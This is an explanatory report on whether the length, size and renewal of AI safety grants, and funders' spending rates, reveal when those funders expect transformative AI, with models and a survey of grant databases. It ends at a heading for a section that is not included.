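# Grant length, size and renewal as measures of how soon AI safety funders expect advanced AI

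## What a funder's time horizon is and what a grant record shows

AI safety research is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Companies that build AI do some of it in-house, and grants fund much of the rest. Funders often have an opinion about when AI will transform the world, and it should affect what they fund, since a research programme that takes ten years to produce results is worth little to a funder who expects the decisive events in three. Few funders publish that opinion, but most publish at least some of their grants, with an amount and often a length, so it is natural to try to infer their opinions from their grants.

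*Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (2024) lists a six-month, $40,000 stipend for Logan Smith to build language-model tools for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend). The Long-Term Future Fund is a small grantmaker with roots in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. A three-year award to a university laboratory, by contrast, is a very ordinary academic grant. Does the difference between the two grants show when each funder expects transformative AI?

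A grant's length alone is weak evidence of how soon its funder expects advanced AI. An independent researcher can start next week and may want only enough money to find out whether an idea works, while a professor who wants to hire a doctoral student has little use for six months of salary. The team behind the ARM Fund, which concentrates on catastrophic risks from AI, has listed grants that it earlier recommended under the Long-Term Future Fund. They include a nine-month stipend for Marius Hobbhahn, two years of funding ($231,608) for Noemi Dreksler at the Centre for the Governance of AI to survey experts and the public, and $200,000 of start-up money for computing at David Krueger's research group in Cambridge, with no length listed. The team's beliefs about AI may have changed between these decisions, but the lengths more likely differ because one grant was a stipend and another paid for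 a survey project.

A useful comparison therefore has to hold the recipient roughly fixed, and it has to be clear about which belief it is looking for.

### Timelines and time horizons

In AI safety, "timelines" means how long people expect AI to take to reach various milestones, as the blogger thezvi puts it in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The milestone that matters here is transformative AI. The RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, who used it to mean AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was then and still is a major funder of AI safety work.

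A funder's *timeline* is its probability distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. A single year summarizes it poorly, because two funders can share a median of 2040 and still disagree about the chance of arrival before 2030. If one puts that chance at 5% and the other at 25%, the second has much more reason to hurry. A distribution can also put substantial probability on transformative AI not arriving this century.

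A funder's *implicit timeline* is the timeline that would best explain its conduct. It can differ from the stated timeline, for example because staff disagree or because programmes continue out of habit. Conduct is also worth examining because people make public statements for reasons other than reporting their beliefs. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. However, one can calculate an implicit timeline for any funder, even an agency that has given three-year awards for decades and never discussed AI timing, and in that case the resulting date would not be evidence of what the agency expects.

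A funder's *time horizon* is how far ahead outcomes still count in its decisions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the same phrase for the length of task that an AI can complete. A short timeline for advanced AI can shorten a funder's time horizon, but so can several other things, and their effects look much alike in a list of grants.

Impatience is the hardest explanation to distinguish from an expectation that advanced AI will come soon, because both can lead a funder to value future results identically. Suppose a funder thinks that transformative AI, if it has not yet arrived, has a 20% chance of arriving in any given year, and that safety research finished after that point is worthless. A result due in three years then has 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, of the value of the same result today. A second funder has no view on AI but values benefits 20% less for each year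 of delay, which economists call discounting. It also arrives at 51%, so on a given day the two funders would choose the same grants. A surprising advance in AI would give the first funder a reason to revise its 20% estimate, but would give the second no reason to change its discount rate or its grants.

Some foundations plan to spend down their endowment, which means giving everything away by a set date and closing. If a founder chose 2035 because she wanted to see the results in her lifetime, the foundation cannot promise support in 2037, and its grants will tend to get shorter as the closing date approaches, even though she didn't choose the date because of AI. A founder might also choose the date based on when she expects advanced AI. The closing date is then the evidence of her expectation, and the shorter grants add little to it.

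Budgets that expire can also make grants longer or shorter. An official whose money lapses at the end of the fiscal year has a reason to commit all of it before then, and can do so by paying for three years of work at once. If the rules forbid commitments beyond the current year, the same deadline leads to one-year grants. In both cases, the grant's length follows from an accounting rule.

Funders that expect advanced AI at the same time may still make different grants. Sarma and colleagues point out that two decision-makers who accept the same forecast can reach different conclusions because they differ in what they value, what they are able to do and how much risk they will bear. So a funder's time horizon is at best indirect evidence of when it expects advanced AI.

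### How far forecasts differ

Funders have many timelines to choose from. One is a revised forecast that the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published on 10 November 2026. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

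A month earlier Hassabis had said that he expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI, within two to three years, which points to 2028 or 2029. Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026) reports that he defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, not just strong scores on narrow tests.

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gives a very different forecast, with a median of 2050. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that this figure refers to AI that outperforms a top-tenth expert at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a human.

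These forecasts span more than twenty years, but they are forecasts of different events. An AI that takes over AI research inside one company might not be able to do a tax lawyer's work, or to do it at an acceptable price. Sarma and colleagues illustrate how much the question matters with a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society, so a computer scientist who says 2030 and an economist who says 2045 may both be right.

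Sarma and colleagues find that people still disagree substantially even when they use the same definition and have the same information. The dates of the forecasts matter too. The institute's panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, half a year before the evidence that most changed the AI Futures Project's forecast. That evidence was a METR report of 5 November, which estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI.

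How far to rely on that report is disputed. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important data, and research that OpenAI released soon afterwards found only a small speed-up on a similar measure. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that influential forecasts greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can handle. By contrast, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that both superforecasters (people with strong records in predicting geopolitical events) and AI experts had expected slower progress. thezvi thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and wants plans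 that work either way. A well-informed funder could hold almost any view in this range.

When interpreting grants, how quickly individual forecasters change their estimates may matter more than how widely forecasters differ. According to Tom's Guide, Hassabis spoke of five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 in May 2026, and 2028 or 2029 in October, though other outlets report different earlier figures. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a median of about 2030 for the superhuman AI researcher before the METR report and 2027 after it. Comparing the project's forecasts requires some care because the milestone also changes between updates. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) concerned an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

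A three-year award outlasts several revisions of this size. A funder that signed one in December 2025 may now think it far too long, but the award will stay in the public list until the end of 2028. One therefore needs the date of the decision to compare a grant with what its funder could have believed at the time.

### From application to renewal

A grant record is less helpful for inferring a funder's time horizon than one might hope. The Long-Term Future Fund publishes more about its reasoning than most funders do, so it is a good case for following a grant from beginning to end.

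Researchers applying for a grant typically propose both a sum and a period, but the public sees almost nothing of their applications. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report on the sixteen months from January 2022, gives an acceptance rate of 50% for applications that passed a first sift and 37.4% for all applications. These rates don't show how much money or time the applicants requested. If someone asked for two years and got six months, that would be evidence about the funder's horizon, but the public record would look the same as if they had asked for six months.

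The next step, the award, leaves the best record, usually the recipient's name, the amount, a line on the purpose and sometimes the length. Public agencies tend to publish fuller records. The US National Science Foundation, for example, keeps a searchable database with start and end dates. The announced length is a promise, but the funder may not be bound to all of it.

Grants are paid after they are awarded, and the amount paid may differ from the award. The fund's 2023 report lists $13.0 million recommended, $12.16 million paid out and, in its heading, a total of $12.6 million. Anyone who calculates an average grant from such a report should say which figure they used. Lists like this one seldom include payment schedules, which would show whether a recipient got the money at once or in instalments.

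Recipients tell the funder how the work went, mostly in private. The funder may then report on the grant publicly, but the gaps in these public reports are not random. The Long-Term Future Fund shows each write-up to the recipient before publication. Its *May 2021* (2021) also mentions anonymous grants, and says that the fund can refer applicants to private donors whose grants need no public report. Those referrals do not appear in the fund's record. *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) says that public reports became optional for recipients from that month. In the 2023 report, 52 recipients, who received $1.41 million in total, had asked for no public report. Their grants averaged about $27,000, against at least $37,000 for all grants in the period, so the write-ups lean towards larger grants.

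In July 2021 the fund also replaced application rounds with rolling applications, which made its grants harder to date. A round dates every grant in it, at least roughly. The 2023 report has one payout date in its heading, 1 April 2023, for grants that go back to January 2022. ChatGPT came out during that period, so readers cannot tell from the heading alone whether the fund made a given grant before or after an event that changed many people's timelines.

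The last measure is renewal, a new grant to the same recipient for continuing work as the old one runs out. In a public list, a renewal may appear only as a second entry under the same name, and a missing second entry is hard to interpret. The funder may have refused, or the work may have been finished. The recipient may also have found a job. In the 2024 recommendations, a grant manager at the Long-Term Future Fund believed that Anthropic had later hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported. For those people the lack of a renewal was probably good news, and it had nothing to do with when anybody expected transformative AI.

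### The funders and the measures

Three groups of funders make most of the grants discussed here. Public agencies, such as the National Science Foundation or the UK's AI Security Institute, spend taxpayers' money under rules that apply well beyond AI. Science philanthropies, such as Schmidt Sciences, are private foundations that support research in many fields and work mostly with universities. Effective-altruist funders grew out of the effective altruism movement or draw mainly on its donors. Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of these, and the Long-Term Future Fund is a small one. People in this last group talk about AI timelines so often that readers may see a timeline behind grant decisions that were made for other reasons.

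Four measures can be used to compare the groups. Length is how long a grant lasts. Size is how much money it provides, which means little until it is divided by the length. For example, Smith's $40,000 for six months is a rate of $80,000 a year, more than the $60,000 that the Long-Term Future Fund gave Adam Shimi in 2021 for a full year of independent alignment research. The renewal rate is the share of expiring grants that lead to another one. It matters because length alone can understate how long a funder supports work, since a funder that renews a one-year grant four times has supported five years of work. The share of multi-year academic awards is the part of a funder's money that goes to universities for more than one year at a time. This share can change even when the other three measures don't. A funder that came to expect transformative AI soon might keep the same terms for every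 kind of grant but send less of its money to laboratories that need a year to hire anyone.

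## How a belief about AI timing could shape the length of a grant

Anyone who infers a funder's timeline from the length of its grants makes five assumptions:

1. The funder has a timeline.
2. The timeline affects which grants the funder makes.
3. Work finished after transformative AI arrives is worth less than the same work finished before.
4. The funder chooses freely how long its grants last.
5. The announced length binds the funder.

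If all five assumptions hold, a funder that expects transformative AI soon should make shorter grants than one that expects it late, and an outsider can infer the expectation from the grant's length. Each assumption fails for some funders. Even if they all held, a grant's length would be weaker evidence of the funder's expectation than it seems, as a small model shows.

### If the yearly chance of arrival is constant

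Suppose a funder thinks that transformative AI, if it hasn't arrived yet, has the same chance of arriving in every year. If the funder's median estimate for its arrival is M years away, the chance that it still hasn't arrived is one half after M years and one quarter after 2M years. A grant that lasts D years therefore has a 0.5^(D/M) chance of ending before transformative AI arrives.

| Length of grant | Median 3 years away | Median 10 years away | Median 25 years away |
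|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| 3 years | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 5 years | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.87 |

A one-year grant will probably end before advanced AI arrives on any of these timelines, so none of the three funders has a reason to avoid one because of AI. A short grant is therefore compatible with any of the timelines. The funder whose median is three years should expect AI to arrive before a five-year grant ends. If it signs one anyway, with no way out, that is some evidence that its median is longer than three years. The same grant does little to separate a median of ten years from one of 25, since the work would probably finish before AI arrives in either case (with probabilities of 0.71 and 0.87).

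Outsiders can't calculate a minimum for a funder's median forecast from the length of a grant, because they don't know how likely the funder needs the grant to be to end before advanced AI arrives. If the funder requires at least a 70% chance, a five-year grant implies a median of at least 9.7 years. If the funder requires only 30%, the same grant implies a median of at least 2.9 years. A funder might accept 30% for a promising enough project.

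Real forecasts are less regular than this. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord discusses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when AI will match or beat the best human experts at nearly any mental task. Kokotajlo's median is four years away, but he gives a 10% chance that it happens within one year and a 10% chance that it takes more than 25. With a constant yearly chance and the same median, those chances would be 16% and 1%.

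*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses a log-normal curve, on which the chance of arrival starts at zero and then rises. In one case, with a median 18 years away, the curve gives about a 5% chance of arrival within three years, while the constant model would give 11%. The table therefore probably exaggerates the danger to a three-year grant. It also leaves out most of the very late arrivals, which are much of the reason to fund long projects.

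### Funders that have no timeline or plan for a late one

A funder may not have a timeline. Committees make many grant decisions, and if one member expects AI in three years and another in 25, they may settle on two-year grants that reflect neither view. Ord thinks one could do a lot worse than to mix the forecasts of three experts who disagree widely, and a committee could average its own members' forecasts in the same way. If half the members have a median forecast of three years and half have a median of 25, a five-year grant has a 59% chance of ending before advanced AI arrives. At an agency where nobody thinks about AI timing, there are no forecasts to average, so a timeline can't be inferred from the length of its grants.

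A funder with a timeline may plan for a date other than the one it thinks most likely. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from the AI research organisation Forethought, distinguishes a scenario's probability from its "leverage", which is how much good a strategy would do if the scenario came about. The note compares full automation of AI research in 2027, 2035 and 2045. For preventing an AI takeover, Forethought puts the highest leverage on timelines of two to ten years. Within that range, researchers who can start immediately do the most good on the shortest timelines, while money does the most good on the longest, because it takes time to build organisations and train people who can use tens of billions of dollars well. A funder could therefore believe that 2027 is more likely than 2035 and still make its grants with 2035 in mind. Forethought describes the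 note as rough and is not very confident in its conclusions.

Ord reaches a similar view about writing another book. He used to think there wasn't enough time, since a book takes about five years to have real impact. But he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, so the project keeps 80% of its value. He says much the same about doctorates, new research fields and training students. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best option about half the time once they consider AI timelines.

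This reasoning can justify long grants even for a funder that expects AI much sooner than Ord does. With a median of three years, a one-year project has a 79% chance of finishing before AI arrives, and a five-year project has a 31% chance. For the same money, the five-year project is the better choice if its results would be worth more than about 2.5 times as much. That is a large difference, but Ord notes that people's best options are often several times better than their second best. A funder could therefore expect AI in three years and still fund a five-year project because its results would be very valuable if AI came late.

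One commenter on Ord's post, who sees a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated within five years, reaches the opposite conclusion and thinks most people should concentrate on short timelines. The commenter argues that this work is more neglected and easier to target, and that it tends to remain useful if AI comes late, whereas work designed for a late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. A funder who agreed would shorten its grants by more than the probabilities alone justify.

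The second assumption is partly true, because a shorter timeline makes a long project less attractive relative to a short one if other things are equal. But two funders usually differ in other ways too, and a difference in their views about leverage can easily matter more than a difference of several years in their median timelines.

### Whether late work loses its value

In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that philanthropists should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, the period in which AI rapidly improves AI, rather than before it. They reject the idea that AI's arrival is a deadline. If they are right, a grant that runs past the arrival date might achieve the most near its end.

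The funding platform Manifund objects in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* that people would then be handing enormous sums to AI systems when humans have already lost much of their influence. A comment on the post quotes thezvi, who argues that by then we will be dead, or will have lost, or will be winning with plenty of money around, and that in each case a donor's savings will achieve far less.

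This dispute is mostly about money, which can be invested until it is needed, but research results can come too late. A method for training a safe system is of little use after somebody has trained an unsafe one, and if AI can do research by then, it may reproduce a five-year project in a week. Cook and Corlouer's model allows for a last half-year in which funders know that AGI is coming. Cook estimates that doubling research money in that period would speed up research by under 4%, compared with 23% in normal times. These are guesses, though, and he says he spent as little as five minutes on some of them. The third assumption seems right for most technical safety research, but less so for work on how societies should govern AI after it arrives.

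A harder problem is that a grant's end date is a poor guide to when its results appear. The model treats a five-year project as worthless until its last day. If the project produces results steadily, a funder with a median of three years can expect to get 59% of them before AI arrives, rather than having a 31% chance of getting them all. People can also become useful long before a grant ends. A doctoral student who has learned to run experiments by the second year can drop the thesis and join an urgent project in the third. A funder who expects AI soon might therefore choose a five-year training grant for what it yields in the first two years.

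The last two assumptions concern the grant's terms. Funders often don't set a grant's length, because a statute, a university's hiring calendar or the applicant's plan already determines it. A funder in that position can still act on its beliefs about AI timing, but only by choosing whom to fund.

The announced length also doesn't always bind the funder. If a funder announces a three-year grant but pays in stages and may stop after the first year, it has committed to one year, so D in the model should be one. A one-year grant can understate how long the funding is likely to last when everyone expects the funder to renew it.

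### Why waiting favours short grants

A funder may prefer four one-year grants to one four-year grant because it can look at the first year's work before paying for the second. That reason applies whatever the funder's median estimate of when advanced AI will arrive.

Suppose a project costs $100,000 a year and has a 50% chance of being good. A good project produces work that the funder values at $200,000 a year, a bad one produces nothing, and after a year the funder can tell which it has. A firm four-year grant costs $400,000 and produces work worth $400,000 on average, so the funder gains nothing. With one-year grants, the funder breaks even on average in the first year and renews only if the project is good. It therefore has a 50% chance of gaining $100,000 a year for three more years, which is an average gain of $150,000.

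This calculation doesn't involve AI. A funder that expected transformative AI in 2100 would have the same reason to make one-year grants, and so would a funder in an unrelated field such as marine biology.

Researchers on short grants also get less done if they can't offer anyone a two-year job or have to spend every autumn on a renewal application. In the example, the one-year grants remain better until these problems reduce the value of a good year from $200,000 to $125,000. That might well happen in a university laboratory but probably wouldn't for a researcher working alone. *We Need Unhobbled Donors* adds that talent, credibility with policymakers and working organisations all take years to build, so giving too early does little harm compared with giving too late.

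The funder is unlikely to learn the arrival date in the meantime. Ord expects the uncertainty about timing to last until the events are upon us, when only crude responses will be possible. One-year grants are useful for learning about the researcher and the idea, which the funder can't do without spending money. A commenter on *Reasons to Sell Frontier Lab Equity to Donate Now* suspects that donors will be wiser in a year mainly because of what they and others do in that year. Manifund likewise wants donors to give more now so that they can check what worked. These arguments don't support leaving the money in the bank, but they are compatible with a long series of short grants.

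### What choices reveal about patience

Economists face a very similar problem when they observe people's choices, such as when to replace a machine or retire, and try to infer the discount factor, which is the weight a person puts on a benefit one period from now relative to the same benefit today. John Rust showed in 1994 that choices alone don't determine it. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) showed that, after making some assumptions about random tastes and the value of one reference option, one can pick any discount factor and find present payoffs for the other options that fit the observed choices perfectly. This is true even for a discount factor of zero, so no pattern of choices can rule out that the person ignores the future completely.

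A simplified example shows how a patient funder and an impatient one could make the same grants. In a standard choice model, the log odds that a funder picks a long grant over a short one equal the long grant's advantage in present payoff plus the discount factor times its advantage in future payoff. If the funder picks the long grant 60% of the time, the log odds are about 0.4. If the long grant's future payoff is also 2 units higher, a discount factor of 0.9 implies that its present payoff is 1.4 units lower than the short grant's, while a factor of 0.3 implies that it is only 0.2 units lower. Both funders would therefore pick long grants equally often if the patient one found them much more trouble to set up and the impatient one only slightly more.

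It would be easier to estimate how much weight people put on the future if something changed a future payoff without changing the present one. Abbring and Daljord (2018) give several examples from other research in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. In one, students deciding whether to buy a textbook care about its expected resale price, which doesn't affect how useful the book is this term. If students buy many more books when the expected resale price goes up, they put a lot of weight on the future.

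For a grantmaker, the equivalent might be a second donor's pledge to double a project's budget from the third year, or a computing centre that will open to the project in three years. Neither would change the first year's work. Suppose such a pledge raises the future advantage of a long grant from 2 units to 3, and the funder then picks the long grant 75% of the time instead of 60%. The log odds of picking it have risen by 0.69 for one extra unit of future advantage, so the discount factor is 0.69.

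In practice, the full equation may have more than one solution, because the discount factor also affects how much the future options are worth. Abbring and Daljord prove that a variable of this kind generally narrows the discount factor to a finite set of values, but not necessarily to one. The variable must also matter to the decision. A pledge for the third year is uninformative if the project would be equally good without it.

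We could not infer the funder's timeline from even a precise discount factor, because the 0.69 combines the funder's patience with its belief that AI won't arrive within the year. If patience alone would give a factor of 0.95, the remainder implies a median arrival about two years away; if it would give 0.75, the median is nearly nine years away. Magnac and Thesmar avoid this difficulty by assuming that people know the true probabilities of future events, which they call quite a strong assumption. That assumption does not help here, because the funder's belief about those probabilities is what we are trying to find out.

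To isolate the effect of a funder's AI forecast on its grants, one would need an event that changes when the funder expects AI but not its patience or the value of this year's research. The release of a powerful new model is a poor candidate because it also gives safety researchers something new to study. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that alignment work becomes more relevant as superhuman AI approaches, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system, which would also raise the value of present work. A report that changes forecasts without giving anyone a new system to study, such as METR's November 2026 estimate of Anthropic's progress, comes closer. One could compare the terms that a funder offered to similar applicants before and after that report.

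### The rate of spending as a rival measure

Instead of grant length, one could measure how fast a funder spends its capital. A funder that expects advanced AI in 2030 has little reason to save for 2045, and the share of its capital that it spends each year depends less than grant length does on whether it funds professors or independent researchers.

Cook and Corlouer's model is the most detailed attempt to connect this rate to a timeline. They imagine a single funder that controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk, and each year decides how much to spend on research and how much on influence over AI developers. Unspent money grows. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve: extra preparation makes little difference at first, then a lot, then little again. The funder picks the spending schedule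 that gives the highest chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates and with a small discount for other catastrophes. Cook and Corlouer obtained roughly these yearly rates for 2022 to 2030:

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

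They estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3% a year and concluded that this was too little.

An earlier arrival means faster spending in every row. But inferring a timeline from a spending rate also requires knowing how hard the funder thinks the problem is. In this model, a funder that spends 15% a year may expect AGI in 2050 and think the problem is easy, while one that spends 8% may expect AGI in 2040 and think the problem is hard. Ranking the two by their spending would put their timelines in the wrong order.

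The spending rate is also difficult to measure. Cook and Corlouer took Open Philanthropy's $80 million of spending on AI risk in 2021 and assumed that at least a sixth of its $17.8 billion was meant for that purpose, which gave a rate of at most 2.6%. If the share was a tenth, the rate was about 4.5%. Capital can also change suddenly. They estimated that effective altruism as a whole had $32.3 billion available, of which $17 billion was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt the month after they published. If a funder's capital halves and its grants stay the same, its spending rate doubles even though its views haven't changed.

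Models also disagree about what a short timeline implies. When Cook later allowed for uncertainty about nearly all of the inputs, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year, although he ran only a few samples. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* finds that the best rate never exceeds 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline, but states that its model isn't correct. Both models assume that donors act as one. Actual funders have to guess what the others will do, and one that expects a lot of new money may save less or more as a result. Cook and Corlouer think the biggest weakness of their model is its poor treatment of research that other people pay for.

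The 2026 argument over saving shows that donors can disagree widely about how fast to spend even when they all take an intelligence explosion seriously. According to Manifund, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund thinks the figure should be 30–50%. It argues that other donors' AI shares will grow just as fast, making money saved now a smaller part of the total later, and that giving now creates organisations that can use more money in a few years. It does not argue that AI will arrive sooner than MacAskill expects, but someone who saw only the two spending rates might well conclude that Manifund had a much shorter timeline.

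Public agencies that spend a yearly budget have no capital to run down, so the rate of spending capital can't be measured for them. For foundations, this rate is most useful alongside grant length, because the two can support opposite conclusions. A foundation in a hurry could commit a third of its capital this year to five-year grants. It would seem patient if judged by grant length alone, although its rate of spending would suggest that it expected to have little use for money later.

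## Measuring how long and how large grants are

Calculating a grant's length and yearly size is easy with the right dates, but some funders publish none, some databases replace the original end date with a later one, and some lists contain payments rather than grants. How one handles these problems can change a funder's calculated average grant length by half a year or more, enough to make one funder look more hurried than another.

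Measuring grant length and size takes five steps: choosing which grants to count, deciding what counts as one grant, coding each grant's length, dividing the amount by the length, and summarising the results. It is best to write down the rules for every step before calculating any averages, because several of the choices are close calls, and someone who expects a certain answer could reach it by deciding each of them in its favour.

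### Which grants to count

The first step is to choose a funder, a range of award dates and a definition of AI safety. The definition is the hardest part. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of €786,060, or about $828,979, to Friedrich Schiller University Jena for a benchmark (a standard test) of whether AI agents can solve certain problems in organic chemistry. One coder might count this as safety research because it measures what AI systems can do, while another might count it as chemistry. Coders can use a funder's own categories to decide such cases for that funder, but an agency that files its AI safety awards under computer science has no matching category. Comparing funders therefore requires a definition that coders can apply to every funder's grant descriptions. Ideally, two people would apply it separately and then compare their lists.

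In its statistics, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) includes renewals among "new awards", according to its *Consolidated glossary*. Comparing those awards with only a small funder's first grants would set a mixture of new and established projects against trial runs. It is safer to keep renewals in both samples and label them as renewals.

The second step is to decide what counts as one grant, because one entry in a public list is not always one grant. Open Philanthropy has a single entry for two grants to the Safe AI Forum, worth $1,167,513 together, and another for $113,372 that went to several individuals. Counting each entry as one grant would exaggerate the average size. Bulk data from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, has the opposite problem, because a five-year project usually has a separate row for each fiscal year.

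A sensible unit is one funding decision for one recipient. If an entry combines several grants that can't be separated, it can count toward the funder's total spending but should stay out of the averages. The coder should also record where the work takes place, since the money may go elsewhere first. For example, Open Philanthropy recommended $35,000 to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit, for research at a university institute, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

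### Promised, committed and actual terms

A grant can have three different lengths. The *promised term* is the length the funder states when it announces the grant. The *committed term* is the part of the promised term that the funder is bound to pay for without a further decision. The *actual term* is how long the grant really lasts, including any extension.

A single grant's committed, promised and actual terms can differ widely. NSF funds its continuing grants in steps. Under NSF's *Chapter VI*, the part of its policy guide that covers awards, each further step depends on satisfactory progress, an approved annual report and available money. If NSF promises such a grant for three years with yearly steps, it initially commits money for only the first year. If the university later takes an extra year to spend the money, the actual term is four years. The grant's length is then one, three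 or four years, depending on the definition.

The extra year in this example is a *no-cost extension*, which NSF's *Request a Change to Your Award* defines as more time without additional funding. Recipients of NSF grants can approve one such extension themselves, for up to 12 months, if they need the time to finish the original work. They only have to give NSF their reasons at least ten days before the grant ends. A grant that lasted four years may therefore include a year that NSF didn't choose.

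The committed term is the right length to use in the earlier probability model, but it can make a funder look more cautious than it is. NSF rarely reduces the later stages of a continuing grant unless it faces a major unexpected budget problem, so a professor can reasonably plan on the whole promised term. Funders also pay in stages for reasons unrelated to AI. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) emphasise in *Designing Scientific Grants* that staged grants are an effective way to get recipients to use the money productively.

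The promised term is best for most comparisons, partly because few funders publish the committed term. The actual term is the least useful for inferring what a funder believed, since it also depends on how quickly the recipient hired people and spent the money. Comparing one funder's promised terms with another's actual terms is the worst option, and it is easy to do by accident because public databases differ in which term they record.

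### What public databases record

NSF's award search covers projects since 1989. For each award, NSF gives a start date, an end date, the type of award, an estimated total and the amount obligated, or legally committed, so far. Comparing the last two figures gives a rough idea of how long NSF has committed to fund the project. For example, if NSF has obligated $200,000 of an estimated $600,000 for a three-year continuing grant, it has probably committed to one year.

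The end date is less reliable. When a university extends its own grant, NSF doesn't issue an amendment, but its electronic systems show the revised date. A search several years later may therefore show the actual term instead of the promised one. NSF can also add up to six months with supplementary money, or up to two years for researchers it considers especially creative. The end dates of older awards may also have changed when NSF approved continued support for a continuing grant, as its 2018 rules allowed.

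An old copy of the database sometimes shows the original end date. NSF (2025) is an archived copy of the award search data from April 2025. If a grant ended in August 2026 according to that copy and ends in August 2027 according to the current search, it has received a one-year extension. This comparison can't detect extensions made before April 2025, so it works best for recent awards. The rules may change soon, because NSF plans to replace the policy guide in early 2027 (NSF, 2026).

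NIH's RePORTER database gives dates for a whole project and for its current budget period. Its end dates can also change. NIAID, one of the NIH institutes, told recipients in guidance archived in 2008 that the agency's internal database would show new end dates after a no-cost extension. NIH publishes weekly or yearly snapshots of RePORTER, and there is an archived set from April 2025, so one can look for the original dates in earlier snapshots.

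Two European databases, UK Research and Innovation's Gateway to Research and the European Commission's CORDIS, list a start date, an end date and an amount for each project. An extension may have changed the end date, so a coder should compare some finished projects with their original announcements before treating the listed end dates as the ones first promised.

The format best suited to this purpose comes from 360Giving, a British charity that maintains a standard for publishing grant data. 360Giving's *Reference* has separate fields for planned and actual dates, so a funder can record an extension without erasing the original plan. It also has fields for the amount the applicant requested and the amount the funder has paid so far. All of these fields are optional, however. A funder must give the award date and the amount, but it can follow the standard without publishing any grant's length.

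US private foundations file Form 990-PF with the tax authorities each year. On it they report the recipient, purpose and amount of each grant they paid that year, but not the grant's length. A foundation that pays $900,000 in three yearly instalments may therefore appear to have made three separate grants of $300,000, and Schmidt Sciences' one-year payments may be instalments of this kind. Foundations also list grants approved for future payment, which is some evidence of how much they have promised beyond the current year.

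Foundations' own websites don't always state how long a grant lasts. For example, the Sloan Foundation's (2026) entry for a $391,680 grant to Harvard gives a year but no term. The grant is for a project on how science should allocate resources and credit as researchers use more AI.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives a grant's length in the description, if at all, so coders have to read the whole description. For example, Open Philanthropy introduced a $582,000 grant to an organisation called FABRIC as general support, with no term, and only later in the entry described it as an exit grant that would cover about one year of operations. An exit grant is a last grant that gives the recipient time to find other funders. A computer search for phrases such as "over two years" would have missed the one-year term.

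| Database | Information about time | Which term it gives |
|---|---|---|
| NSF award search | Start and end dates | Promised, or actual after an extension; obligated money helps to estimate the committed term |
| NIH RePORTER | Dates of the project and the budget period | Promised, or actual after an extension |
| Gateway to Research | Start and end dates | Promised or actual; needs checking |
| CORDIS | Start and end dates | Promised or actual; needs checking |
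| 360Giving | Planned and actual dates, all optional | Promised and actual, in separate fields |
| Form 990-PF | The tax year of each payment | None |
| Coefficient Giving | Sometimes a length in the description | Promised |

### Coding five grants

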